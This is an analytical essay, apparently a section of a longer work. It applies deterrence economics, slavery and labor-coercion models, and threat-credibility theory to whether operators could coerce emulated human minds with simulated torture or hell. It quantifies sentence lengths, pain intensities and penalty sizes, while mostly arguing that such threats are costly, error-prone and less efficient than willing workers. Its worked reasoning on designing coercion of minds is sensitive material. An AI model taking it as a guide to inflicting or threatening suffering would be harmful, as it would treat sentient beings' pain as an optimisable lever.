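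The trade fails if offenders prefer risk, because crime then rises as p falls, even when p × f stays the same. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. In Becker's model this is true only of people who prefer risk, and who would choose a small chance of a thousand years over an even chance of two. Becker cites research by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven felonies in American states that usually found this pattern.

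Under the model, an operator also has little reason to build a hell for minds it already controls. Better detection lowers the optimal punishment, and Becker suggests that this may be why punishments became milder as policing improved. An operator who generates everything an emulation perceives, and can record everything it does, should be able to catch offenders easily. Extreme penalties make more sense against people the operator cannot watch, such as a living person whose brain scan the operator holds.

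### How much a thousand years weighs beforehand

Becker values a prison term by its discounted cost, so years further in the future count for less. Suppose a person discounts future suffering continuously at a rate r per year. Viewed from the start, a constant punishment lasting T years weighs as much as

(1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

undiscounted years. As T grows, this approaches 1 ÷ r but never exceeds it.

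| Length of sentence | Weight with no discounting | At 1 percent a year | At 5 percent | At 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 1.98 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 30 years | 30 years | 25.9 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 | 20 | 10 |

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, lengthening a sentence from thirty years to a thousand adds only half a year to its weight. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand years weighs less than four days, while a 1-in-2 chance of two years weighs about eleven months. Once the chance of punishment falls below about 1 in 11, no sentence of constant severity, however long, deters as much as a 1-in-2 chance of two years.

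Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes in a summary of the research that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. This would make a rare punishment more frightening than its odds justify, but to close the gap here, people would have to mistake a 1-in-1,000 chance for a 1-in-11 chance.

Discounting may also be the wrong model for pain. According to *Deterrence*, a chapter in a series on criminal justice reform, delaying a fine is always advantageous, but it is not irrational to want to get other punishments over with. Someone who dreads pain may give a later year of it as much weight as the first, even in a thousand-year sentence.

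A living prisoner's subjective time and clock time pass together, so studies of prisoners cannot show whether people discount future punishment by subjective time or by clock time. For an emulation run a million times faster than real time, the last year of a thousand-year sentence begins less than nine hours after the first. Someone who discounts by clock time, at 10 percent a year, would take only about 0.01 percent off that last year, so the sentence would keep nearly its full weight. The ten-year limit applies only to people who discount by subjective time.

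People could reasonably discount future punishment by either clock time or subjective time. If they discount it because something might intervene, such as a pardon or the operator's bankruptcy, they should use clock time, since a simulated sentence that ends by evening leaves little time for a rescue. If they care less about what they will feel after centuries of other experience, subjective time fits better. A living person who hears that a copy of them will suffer for a thousand subjective years tomorrow would probably think of it all as happening tomorrow. Discounting is therefore a weaker objection to the deterrent value of a fast simulated hell than to that of keeping a living prisoner alive for a thousand years.

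Making the pain more intense avoids this limit, even for people who discount by subjective time. Doubling the pain doubles the weight of the sentence at any discount rate. At a rate of 10 percent, one year of punishment would weigh as much as an endless one if the pain were ten and a half times as bad, and it would need a thousandth of the computing required for a thousand-year sentence. Nobody knows whether an emulated brain could feel pain ten times worse than pain that is already severe, but an operator who could cause it would have no reason to make the punishment long.

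### When every offense earns the maximum

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a 1970 essay, George Stigler (1974) objected that Becker's reasoning overlooked how offenders choose between crimes. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, a person who has committed one faces no greater penalty for going on to murder. If a thief will lose a hand for taking five dollars, he "had just as well take $5,000". Economists call the extra discouragement from committing a worse crime marginal deterrence, and it requires expected punishment to rise with the seriousness of the offense.

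Suppose an operator threatens a thousand years of punishment for any disobedience. An emulation that has sent one forbidden message already faces the maximum, so the threat gives it no reason to stop before sabotaging the servers or deleting a witness. It may even have a reason to go further, if a larger crime makes it more likely to escape punishment for the smaller one. The threat might make the first offense rarer, but the emulations that committed it anyway would be more dangerous.

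Grading punishments by length provides no marginal deterrence for a mind that discounts subjective time at 10 percent a year, if even the shortest sentence is very long. A thousand years for a forbidden message and a million for sabotage would both count as ten years. Grading by intensity would work better. The operator could also pursue serious offenses harder, as Stigler says governments do, so that both the chance of punishment and its severity rise with the offense.

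If the operator reserves the hell for the worst offense, lesser offenses need lesser punishments. A two-year sentence deters no one without a reasonable chance of capture, so the operator still has to pay for policing to catch lesser offenders.

### Mistakes, lotteries and reluctant juries

Any system of punishment sometimes punishes innocent people, and Stigler points out that this encourages crime. Someone deciding whether to offend compares the chance p of punishment if guilty with the chance q of punishment if innocent. For a person who is neutral about risk, the deterrent is

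(p − q) × f

Suppose q is 1 in 2,000. Wrongful punishment then reduces the deterrent by 0.1 percent if p is 1 in 2, but by half if p is 1 in 1,000. Raising f does not change these proportions. A policy of rare convictions and severe sentences is therefore much more sensitive to mistakes than ordinary policing.

Mistakes would also do far more harm. In a population of ten million, a one-in-a-million chance of wrongful punishment would send ten innocent people to the hell for a total of 10,000 years, the same total the ten guilty thieves serve. With two-year sentences, the ten innocent people would serve a total of twenty years. Becker said in a later lecture that the state should take into account the likelihood of punishing innocent people. Emulation could raise that likelihood, since investigators might confuse copies that share memories and habits. A sentence run at high speed could also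 end before anyone had time to appeal.

Even when every prisoner is guilty, chance decides which 10 thieves suffer for a thousand years each and which 9,990 go free. Becker allows that society might count this inequality as a loss in itself. One measure of it is the standard deviation of the punishment divided by its average, which is the square root of (1 − p) ÷ p. This is 1 when p is 1 in 2, and about 32 when p is 1 in 1,000. Offenders who dislike risk would also suffer from the uncertainty. Garvie and Keeler (1994) cite a result by Polinsky and Shavell that a fine below the maximum can be best when offenders dislike risk.

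A threatened punishment never has to be carried out only if it deters everyone. Becker thinks people who act on impulse respond relatively little to the size of a punishment, and that the young and the insane are probably deterred less than others because future consequences affect them less. In a large population, some of these people would offend under any threat. The operator would then have to inflict the punishment or reveal that the threat was empty.

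Judges and juries may refuse to apply a penalty they find monstrous. Becker's model accounts for this by having the cost of a conviction rise with the severity of the punishment. Past some point, a harsher sentence makes enforcement more expensive, and the case for pushing the probability of conviction toward zero fails even if offenders dislike risk. He notes that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes but that the authorities seldom carried it out. A private operator would not need a jury and could automate the punishment so that no employee had to approve it, but this would also remove the people most likely to notice a mistake.

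### What deters people in practice

Reviews of the research on crime agree that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) reports that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find a modest one at most. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) finds considerable evidence that police and good legal jobs reduce crime, and far less that harsher punishment does. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

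The death penalty is probably the closest thing in these studies to a maximum punishment. A National Academy of Sciences summary, quoted in the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), concludes that the research cannot show whether executions raise homicide rates, lower them or leave them unchanged. The institute also warns that even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals see only a slim chance of capture, which is the situation in which a simulated hell is supposed to save money.

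One of the cleanest tests of whether harsher punishment deters crime relies on American courts treating people more harshly from the day they turn 18. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) followed 64,073 people in Florida who had been arrested before they were 17, and tracked their risk of arrest for serious crimes week by week. Little else that affects crime changes suddenly on an eighteenth birthday, so a sudden drop in arrests at 18 would show that the harsher penalties deterred people.

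Among those arrested, the share sentenced to jail or prison as adults rose from about 3 percent to 17 percent, and the expected time in custody increased by roughly 230 percent. Yet the odds of arrest fell by only 1.8 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a drop of more than about 11 percent.

Lee and McCrary's model predicts that arrests would have fallen by more than 90 percent if young offenders discounted the future by about 5 percent a year, as economists usually assume. The standard version of the model matches even the largest drop consistent with the data only if offenders discount by 29 percent a day. At that rate, an endless sentence carries the same weight as about three undiscounted days. A more flexible version allows more patience, but its best estimate still implies that suffering a year away counts for at most 2.2 percent of suffering today,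 which would give an endless sentence the weight of about three undiscounted months.

It is hard to believe that anyone cares so little about next week. Lee and McCrary acknowledge that offenders may greatly underestimate the risks and punishments they face, and that the statistics don't rule out greater patience. An operator can fix ignorance more easily than impatience, by showing each emulation exactly what will happen to it.

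Other studies have found larger effects. Economists usually report them as elasticities, the percentage change in crime for each 1 percent increase in punishment. Lee and McCrary put the strongest elasticity for sentence length that their data and model allow at −0.13. They compare it with two other cases:

- California's "three strikes" law requires at least 25 years for a third felony after two serious or violent ones. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions with people who had stood trial for two but been convicted of one. The law reduced offending by about 20 percent while raising expected sentences by at least 300 percent, an elasticity of about −0.07.
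- In 2006 Italy released many prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Drago and colleagues found an elasticity of −0.74 after seven months and about −0.45 after a year.

The Italian result is the best evidence here that severity can matter. The effect may be larger because each prisoner faced a specific number of extra months if he reoffended and had just experienced prison. An operator could reproduce both conditions. However, the estimate assumes that prisoners with more time left were otherwise as likely to reoffend as the rest.

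These numbers give a rough idea of what would happen if a court replaced a 1-in-2 chance of two years with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand. The sentence becomes 500 times longer and the chance of punishment 500 times smaller. If the elasticity for certainty is −0.25, a moderate value that Lee and McCrary use as an example, crime would roughly double with a severity elasticity of −0.13 and fall by 95 percent with the Italian figure of −0.74. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because no study covers changes anywhere near this large, and an elasticity measured over months should shrink if people discount later centuries. But the case for extreme sentences depends on extending the highest estimate of severity's effect far beyond the evidence.

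Certainty may matter more than severity partly because being caught has consequences of its own. *Deterrence* mentions informal sanctions such as censure, which can follow whatever sentence a court imposes. An emulated worker might likewise lose its team's trust as soon as the operator exposed it.

Long sentences also reduce crime by keeping offenders locked up. In Florida, people arrested just before turning 18 had about a 20 percent chance of another arrest within 30 days, compared with about 10 percent for those arrested just after. Lee and McCrary attribute most of this difference to longer custody. An operator can get the same protection painlessly by pausing an emulated offender. The operator can also punish within seconds, so emulation offers more certainty and speed, which Tyler ranks above severity.

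### Belief in religious hell

Many people already believe that wrongdoers may suffer after death, for far longer than any sentence a court could impose. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012) tested whether countries where more people believe this have less crime, in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*. They combined surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries, conducted between 1981 and 2007, with official rates for ten crimes, mostly from 2003 to 2008.

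Belief in hell predicted less crime, and belief in heaven predicted more. With the other belief held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in hell went with a 1.94-standard-deviation decrease in crime, and the same increase in belief in heaven went with a 1.96-standard-deviation increase. The pattern appeared for eight of the ten crimes, all except kidnapping and human trafficking. It remained after adjusting for national income, inequality, imprisonment, life expectancy, urbanization, personality, dominant religion, belief in God and attendance at services.

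These effects are unusually large because belief in heaven and belief in hell nearly always go together. Two factors cannot explain more than all the variation in crime, so coefficients of this size are possible only if the beliefs have a correlation of at least 0.87 across countries. If both beliefs rise by one standard deviation, their effects nearly cancel and predicted crime hardly changes. The analysis therefore depends on the gap between the two beliefs.

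Rees (2012), in *Does belief in a compassionate god increase murder rates?*, shows why this gap is hard to interpret. A country where 95 percent believe in heaven and 50 percent in hell has the same 45-point gap as one where 50 percent believe in heaven and 5 percent in hell, though the two countries are probably very different. Rees suggests that the gap might measure belief in a compassionate God, but thinks the data have too many problems to support strong conclusions.

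Experiments provide stronger evidence that expecting forgiveness weakens restraint than that belief in hell strengthens it. In one experiment described by Shariff and Rhemtulla, Christians spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing human, or a neutral subject. They then paid themselves for solving anagrams. Those who wrote about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much on average. Those who wrote about a punishing God took less than 50 cents too much and did not differ significantly from the neutral group. The neutral group stole so little that the experiment could not have detected a reduction.

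The cross-country result could also have other causes. Crime may change what people believe, and a country's institutions may affect both. The crime figures come from governments, so a country with diligent police may seem to have more crime than one where victims do not report it. The study also does not show that individuals who believe in hell commit fewer crimes. Shariff and Rhemtulla recommend collecting data on individuals, which a convincing replication would need.

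Even if fear of hell reduces crime, the severity of the punishment may not be the reason. Shariff and Rhemtulla argue that divine punishment has an advantage over human justice because believers expect God to see every offense and never misjudge one. For a believer with no hope of forgiveness, hell is certain as well as terrible. Religious hell therefore cannot show whether a terrible punishment deters people who think they will probably escape it. A simulated hell could replace the police only if it deterred such people.

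## Whether threats of pain would make emulated workers produce more

A threat that deters theft only has to stop people from doing something. An employer also needs workers to try hard, notice problems and use their judgment, and fear may be a poor way to get them to do this. The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about this in 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*.

### Caplan's case for threats

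Caplan gave five reasons for his prediction that humans would keep most ems as slaves:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would control the first ems, and without legal or moral barriers, slavery would be one of their options.
3. Law and morality aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that the owner doesn't know what they are capable of.
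4. Tests on copies remove this reason. The owner could give the test copies life-or-death incentives, then threaten every later copy with "horrible pain" if it did less than its best.
5. Kindness would cost more as the em economy grew, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

His claim about sympathy is a guess. In a later post on Econlib, the website that hosted his blog, he predicted that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. His evidence was episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as a character turns out to be a machine. A reader responded with a short story about a household robot whose shrieks of pain make its human attacker feel guilty.

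The economic argument depends on what the owner knows about each worker's ability. Caplan noted in an earlier exchange on Econlib that an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of them. He thinks slave owners used rewards as well as threats because they couldn't tell how much each slave was able to do. An owner of emulated workers could learn how much a worker was able to do by testing copies of that worker.

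Hanson objected that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labor, according to research on motivating workers. Caplan replied that this research covers people who are free to quit. He thinks terror also works on complex tasks if the workers can't leave. His example is the Soviet nuclear program, whose top scientists, he says, worked "in the shadow of death" and succeeded quickly. But the Soviet scientists took about four years from the start of the crash program in 1945, even with an American design that spies had obtained. The Americans had taken about three years, without such a design or death threats. The Soviet state also rewarded its successful scientists generously, so the example shows that people can do excellent work under threat, but it doesn't show that the threat improved their work.

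### Hanson's oarsmen

Hanson gave his fullest answer in the Overcoming Bias post *Oarsman Pay Parable*, which is about a boss trying to get men to row a galley. If the boss can watch each man, he can whip anyone who rows less hard than he could. He doesn't have to watch all the time if the penalty is large enough. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. He could let the rowers punish each other, but they would also use that power for their own ends. If he learns only how long the voyage took, a rower gains little by working hard, because that time depends on so many other things.

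The economist Steven Cheung claimed that men who towed boats along Chinese rivers agreed to hire someone to whip them so that nobody could shirk. If true, this would suggest that a team can want its own punishment, but the blog post *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them* (2022) criticizes social scientists for repeating the story without evidence.

The boss may also not know how hard each man can row, so he has to leave most of them some slack to avoid punishing them for failing to do the impossible. This slack is an information rent, the economists' term for what a worker gains by knowing something the boss doesn't. Hanson accepts that copying would reduce this rent. But a captain deciding whether to wait in port for more cargo relies on facts that did not exist when anyone tested him. Hanson argues that most information rents in modern jobs come from this kind of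 local knowledge, and that even a boss who knows a worker in great detail has to give the worker a reason to use local knowledge well.

### How a threat punishes workers who did their best

Hanson writes that even the strongest possible incentives can fail when measurement is noisy enough. An operator who can make a punishment almost arbitrarily long has a reply to this, but the reply is expensive. Suppose a task succeeds with probability h if the worker tries hard and s if it slacks, and the operator sees only whether the task succeeded. Trying hard is as unpleasant for the worker as e hours of pain, and the penalty for failure is f hours of pain. Trying hard is then worthwhile for the worker if

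(h − s) × f > e

so the operator needs a penalty of at least e ÷ (h − s). A worker who always tries hard still fails sometimes, and on average suffers (1 − h) × f hours of pain per task. The table assumes that e is one hour.

| Role of luck | Success with effort | Success without effort | Smallest effective penalty | Average pain per task for a worker who always tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99% | 19% | 1.25 hours | 45 seconds |
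| Moderate | 90% | 70% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Large | 60% | 58% | 50 hours | 20 hours |

Even when luck plays a large role, the operator can frighten workers into trying hard by threatening them with 50 hours of pain if they fail. But 40 percent of tasks still fail, and each failure means 50 hours of pain for a worker who did nothing wrong. If a task takes ten hours, workers spend on average twice as long in pain as at work, while the success rate rises only from 58 to 60 percent. Output per hour of computing falls by almost two-thirds. When luck plays a moderate role, output per hour of computing rises by about 22 percent, so the operator gains from the threat if it does no other damage.

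With moderate luck, making the penalty harsher than necessary gains nothing. Doubling it to ten hours gets no more effort from workers who already try hard, but doubles their average pain to an hour per task. The operator could save computing time by making the pain shorter and more intense, but these workers would suffer just as much.

Testing copies can make the problem worse if the operator mistakes luck for ability. Suppose 36 equally able copies do the same job as well as they can, and the operator makes the best result the quota for everyone. A later copy that tries just as hard has only a 1-in-37 chance of beating it. If the operator sets the quota so low that 99 percent of diligent copies meet it, a copy that slacks a little will usually meet it too.

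### Work that needs effort and work that needs care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, offers a different reason why threats suit some jobs better than others. He assumes that jobs require effort and care in different proportions, and that an employer can use either ordinary rewards or close supervision backed by pain. Pain is good at producing effort but bad at producing care, so he expects owners to drive slaves with pain in effort-intensive work and reward them in care-intensive work, perhaps with their freedom.

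He draws on psychological research about arousal, the state of alertness that fear and anger increase. He notes that anger makes people more efficient at physical tasks but not at mental ones. He also quotes a claim that the stress of battle leaves no more than 20 to 25 percent of men under attack able to fire their rifles. That figure resembles one published by the military writer S. L. A. Marshall, whose evidence historians have since questioned.

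Fenoaltea's historical evidence is better. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free, skilled men cut it from the seam. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred paying their slaves bonuses to whipping them. Even galleys needed more than brute effort, because the best arrangement of oars required skilled rowers.

He also compares how much property slaves could destroy. On farms in the American South, each slave worked with about $200 worth of buildings, animals and other assets that carelessness or malice could ruin, roughly a quarter of an average slave's price. In Roman Italy, planting an iugerum of vines (a quarter of a hectare) cost about as much as an ordinary slave, and one man tended about five iugera, so he could damage vines worth several times his own price. The Roman agricultural writer Columella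 advised landowners to choose overseers who could manage men without cruelty, and to let slaves rest in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill.

The theory would be more convincing if Fenoaltea had a way to classify jobs before looking at how owners treated the workers. Slave miners in the Colombian Chocó often gained their freedom, which seems to contradict his theory. He replies that their work, separating precious metal from river deposits, required care. That is plausible, but if he can reclassify jobs freely, the theory could fit almost any evidence.

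Caplan and Hanson both accept that owners treated artisan slaves better than field slaves, but they disagree about why. Caplan attributes it to owners' ignorance of what an artisan could produce, and Hanson to the complexity of the work. If owners were lenient because they didn't know a slave's ability, owners of emulations would lose that reason, since they could measure ability by testing copies. Tests would help much less if what owners lacked was knowledge of the circumstances of each job. And if fear itself makes people careless, as Fenoaltea argues, threats would work badly even for an owner who knew everything.

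### Workers with bad alternatives

Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped*, asks which workers an employer would hurt. He uses a principal–agent model, economists' standard model of an employer who sees what a worker produces but not how hard the worker tried. The worker has no money to pay fines, so the employer can only pay wages or inflict pain. The worker accepts any contract at least as good as their best alternative, which the employer cannot change. Under these assumptions, threatening pain can be rational, and employers inflict it on people whose alternatives are bad. A worker with better alternatives can insist on better treatment whether the result is good or bad.

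Chwe applies this to the industrial revolution, when employers beat child laborers but not adults. His working paper, *Violence in Incentives*, cites the economist Clark Nardinelli's 1982 study of corporal punishment in British factories. In a passage quoted in *More Stephen Cheung, from my Manufacturing Discontent*, Nardinelli argued that a firm in a competitive industry would have to pay children more if it beat them. The critic who quoted him doubted that any child would make such a calculation. The political scientist Chris Blattman, writing for Good Authority, sums up the research by saying that violence motivates people who have very bad options or are easy to control. In an excerpt on Equitable Growth, he cites British child laborers and child soldiers in Uganda as examples.

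In Chwe's model, an employer takes the worker's alternatives as given. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), the employer can make them worse, for instance by hiring guards or confiscating identity papers. A worker who refuses the job gets u, the value of the outside option, minus g, the harm the employer has prepared for people who refuse. A worker who accepts chooses a level of effort, which determines the probability a that the project succeeds. The employer pays a wage w after success and inflicts a punishment p after failure. Inflicting p costs the employer nothing, but each additional unit of g costs more than the last.

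If c is what the effort costs the worker, and c′ is the rate at which that cost rises with a, the best contract satisfies two equations:

w + p = c′

a × w − (1 − a) × p − c = u − g

The first condition is that the gap between success and failure must be large enough to induce the effort. The second is that the job must be exactly as good for the worker as refusing it. For example, suppose the employer wants an 80 percent chance of success. The effort required lowers the worker's payoff by 3 units and takes a gap of 10 to induce, and refusing the job is worth 4.

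| Coercion g | Wage after success | Punishment after failure | Average wage bill | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

Each unit of coercion reduces the wage by one unit, but the employer saves that money only when the project succeeds. Coercion is therefore worth more to employers who demand more effort, and employers who coerce more also demand more effort. For the same reason, workers with worse outside options face more coercion and work harder. But the worker always loses more than the employer gains. At a coercion level of g = 3, the worker loses 3 and the employer saves 2.4, before paying for the coercion.

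Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found high productivity on Southern slave plantations. It could also explain why labor shortages had opposite effects in different places. After the Black Death, Western European serfs could leave for the cities, and serfdom declined. When population later fell in Eastern Europe, cities were few and weak, Western demand for grain was high, and serfdom grew harsher. These interpretations of known events fit the model well but don't test it.

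### What would change for an emulation

The formal models already assume that employers spend little to inflict pain, so cheap hardware would mostly bring reality closer to the models. More severe pain would let the operator motivate workers on riskier tasks, with the harm to honest workers shown above. It might also make workers think less well. According to the inverted-U hypothesis in psychology, a little anxiety improves performance and a lot harms it. *Agency and Anxiety* builds this hypothesis into a standard model of incentives. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed, but if it is right, a sufficiently frightening threat could make workers achieve less even though they tried harder. An operator could test copies to find the most productive level of fear, which might be close to zero for complex work.

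Better monitoring helps Caplan's argument most. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in standard incentive models, an employer who observes effort perfectly never has to punish anyone, because nobody slacks. An operator could record everything an emulation saw and did, and perhaps learn to recognize effort from its brain activity. The operator could also run two copies of a worker from the same saved moment on the same task, so that differences in circumstances could not explain why one did worse. But this doubles the computing required, and if both copies slack in the same way, comparing them would not show it.

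A complete recording also doesn't show whether a decision was good. To judge an engineer's design, a supervisor needs to understand the problem about as well as the engineer does. If one emulated supervisor can check ten workers, supervision adds about 10 percent to the computing cost. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, the cost doubles, and somebody still has to motivate the supervisor. The operator may need to run supervisors fast enough to keep up with the workers.

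Threats are stronger against workers who can't leave, both in Chwe's model and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's. An emulation whose only alternative is deletion or more pain has about the worst outside option possible, and Nardinelli's argument about higher pay would no longer apply. But it could still do damage. Fenoaltea's Roman slave could ruin vines worth several times his price, and an emulated programmer with access to the company's servers might destroy millions of times what it earns in an hour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that more productive workers face more coercion, which gives coerced workers a reason to avoid becoming more useful to their employer. They may neglect to learn the job or even sabotage the employer's equipment.

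Resentment does less damage when workers are easy to replace. An operator can restore a resentful worker from an earlier copy, losing anything useful it has learned since, or rely on spurs, the temporary copies that end when a task does. Fenoaltea suggests that Roman landowners sometimes hired outside gangs for heavy digging because driving their own slaves with pain would have lost them the slaves' future goodwill. A copy that exists for an hour has no future goodwill to lose, though it may still have time to hide a fault in a program.

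Operators could also replace unproductive workers instead of hurting them. One reader of Overcoming Bias asked why anyone would bother with torture when they could copy whichever ems were already doing best. Caplan partly agrees, since he thinks docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. If he is right, an owner who can choose willing workers should rarely need to hurt any.

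Hanson doubts that the most docile people would be the best workers. He found no data on docility among slaves, but reports in the Overcoming Bias post *Future of Slavery* that personality researchers associate passivity most strongly with neuroticism, which goes with lower productivity. However, an operator needs only someone who is both good at the job and glad to do it, and there are probably many such people among billions.

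Abundant copies also reduce what an owner could gain by coercion. In the table above, the employer profits by paying a lower wage, but can save little if wages are already close to the cost of hardware. Another reader of Hanson's post cited the economist Evsey Domar, who argued that slavery is profitable where labor is scarce. Fenoaltea likewise sees no point in owning men who produce no more than their subsistence. Even a small loss of quality would then make the enslaved workers a bad investment.

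### Which jobs would suit threats

Threats would work best in jobs where effort matters more than care, success depends little on luck, a program can easily check the result, and the worker has no access to anything valuable. Labeling thousands of images is an example, because the operator can mix in images whose correct labels it knows, and a short-lived copy that sees only the images has little chance to do damage. Hanson accepts that full control by pain would probably be more efficient for some jobs, and he thinks threats plausibly raised output on American plantations. However, ordinary software can often do the jobs where threats would work best, and it doesn't need to be threatened.

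Hard problems with easily checked answers look like a better use for a human mind, but threats are less suited to them. A program can check a mathematical proof in seconds, so a worker can't pass off a false one. Yet even a brilliant mathematician might work for a year without finding a proof, and the operator could not tell bad luck from laziness. To make the threat effective, the operator would have to punish many mathematicians who had done their best.

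For most complex work, including research, management and software maintenance, Hanson has the better argument. Caplan is right that we can learn little about workers who can't quit from those who can, and nobody has data on highly skilled workers whose owners can copy them and hurt them at will. The economist David Kreps has argued that standard incentive theory is of "negative help" in understanding complex jobs that depend on commitment, so formal models may miss much of what motivates people in those jobs. But the operator would be choosing between frightened workers and willing ones who cost the same to run. The willing workers would be the better investment unless fear made people do complex work better, which no evidence here suggests.

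## Whether nearly costless threats are believed

A threat of pain works only if the worker believes both that the operator will punish refusal (credibility) and that the operator will spare anyone who complies (assurance). The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives the example of a gunman who says "One more step and I shoot." The warning works only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him.

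### When giving in is worth it

Let C be what complying costs the target, and let H be the harm of the punishment in the same units. The target thinks the operator will punish with probability q after a refusal and with probability a after compliance. Refusing then costs q × H on average, and complying costs C + a × H, so the target does better by complying if

C < (q − a) × H

Stigler's formula for wrongful convictions has the same form, with innocence in place of compliance.

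Suppose an operator demands a month of unwanted labor and threatens ten years of isolation. If a month of isolation is as bad as a month of the labor, C is 1 and H is 120. The target should comply if q exceeds a by more than 1/120, or about 0.8 percentage points. Isolation is probably worse than labor, so a smaller gap might be enough. The table shows the most labor a target should accept from three kinds of operator.

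| What the target believes about the operator | q | a | Most labor worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It usually keeps its word | 90% | 10% | 96 months |
| It is almost certainly bluffing | 2% | 0% | 2.4 months |
| It punishes nearly everyone | 99.5% | 99% | 0.6 months |

The target does the month of labor for the operator who is almost certainly bluffing, but not for the one who punishes nearly everyone, even though the target is almost sure that the second operator will punish a refusal.

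The operator can more easily assure the target that compliance will prevent punishment when it only wants the target to refrain from something. Schelling points out that each day the target refrains and goes unpunished confirms this assurance. When a threat is meant to make someone act, which he calls "compellence," the target has to act first and hope the punishment is withheld. The operator may also make further demands, as blackmailers do. If the chance of another demand after each month of labor is 90 percent, a target who always gives in will work for ten months on average. At 99 percent, the average is 100 months, and the target should refuse the first demand even from the operator who usually keeps its word.

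### What happens as punishment gets cheaper

According to the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, a threat is credible if carrying it out is in the threatener's interest. Once a worker has refused, punishing it will not recover the lost month of labor. The operator may still want to punish it to deter other workers from refusing, but only if deterring them is worth more than the infliction cost. As that cost falls, the target has less reason to expect a bluff, and q rises.

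The same saving can raise a. Expense may be all that stops some operators from hurting a worker who has complied, whether out of spite or to keep the others frightened.

Which effect is larger depends on how many such operators there are. Suppose an operator's gain from punishing a target who refused is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million. Some operators would also gain up to $200,000 from punishing a target who complied, and the rest would gain nothing from it. Each operator punishes if the gain exceeds the cost. The table shows the most labor a target should accept to avoid ten years of isolation.

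| Cost of inflicting the ten years | q | Most labor, if 1 in 10 operators would gain from hurting the compliant | Most labor, if half would |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 40% | 48 months | 48 months |
| $200,000 | 80% | 96 months | 96 months |
| Almost nothing | 100% | 108 months | 60 months |

The middle row is close to the cost of simulating ten years at 2026 prices, using the lowest estimate of the computation a brain needs. Below that cost, cheaper punishment strengthens the threat if fewer than a fifth of operators would gain from hurting people who comply, and weakens it if more would. The dollar amounts are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Once punishment is cheap enough that hardly anyone doubts the threat, making it cheaper still mostly weakens the assurance that people who comply will be spared.

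### Evidence from ultimatums and drones

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether threats are more believable when using force takes little money or risk. In *Cheap Threats*, Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that they are less believable. If making a threat is expensive or dangerous, people who don't mean it tend to keep quiet, so those who make one anyway show that they care about the outcome. In her view, volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones and borrowed money have made wars less of a burden on the United States, so weak states no longer read an American threat as a sign of resolve.

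Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, reviews her evidence. By her count, American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent of the time afterwards. But there are only 11 Cold War cases and 8 later ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. One is a nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Chinese officials. Another is the 1972 bombing of North Vietnam, which produced almost the same agreement that Hanoi had accepted three months earlier. If all three count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent.

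Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that costs almost nothing to carry out. In Pfundstein Chamberlain's own case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi expected the United States to drop some bombs and then lose interest. They doubted that it would fight a long ground war, which was still expensive. Sechser concludes that American force was not cheap enough for the threats to be believed.

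Amy Zegart (2014) challenged the assumption that costly signals are the most credible. Quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), she argues that the test of resolve is now whether a country can keep fighting, and that drones help because losing them doesn't mean coffins and bereaved families at home. Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, adds that drones can make precise punishment more certain. Its survey of 259 foreign military officers found that they considered costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. The survey measured what officers believe, and they might behave differently under a real threat. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart expects low-cost threats to work against opponents who have no drones themselves. An emulation is in a similar position,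 since it usually cannot retaliate against its operator.

Zegart's argument about credibility fits emulations better. Occupation costs more than bombing, but the tenth year of a simulated punishment costs no more than the first. An operator needs little determination to continue, so the target learns little by asking how determined the operator is.

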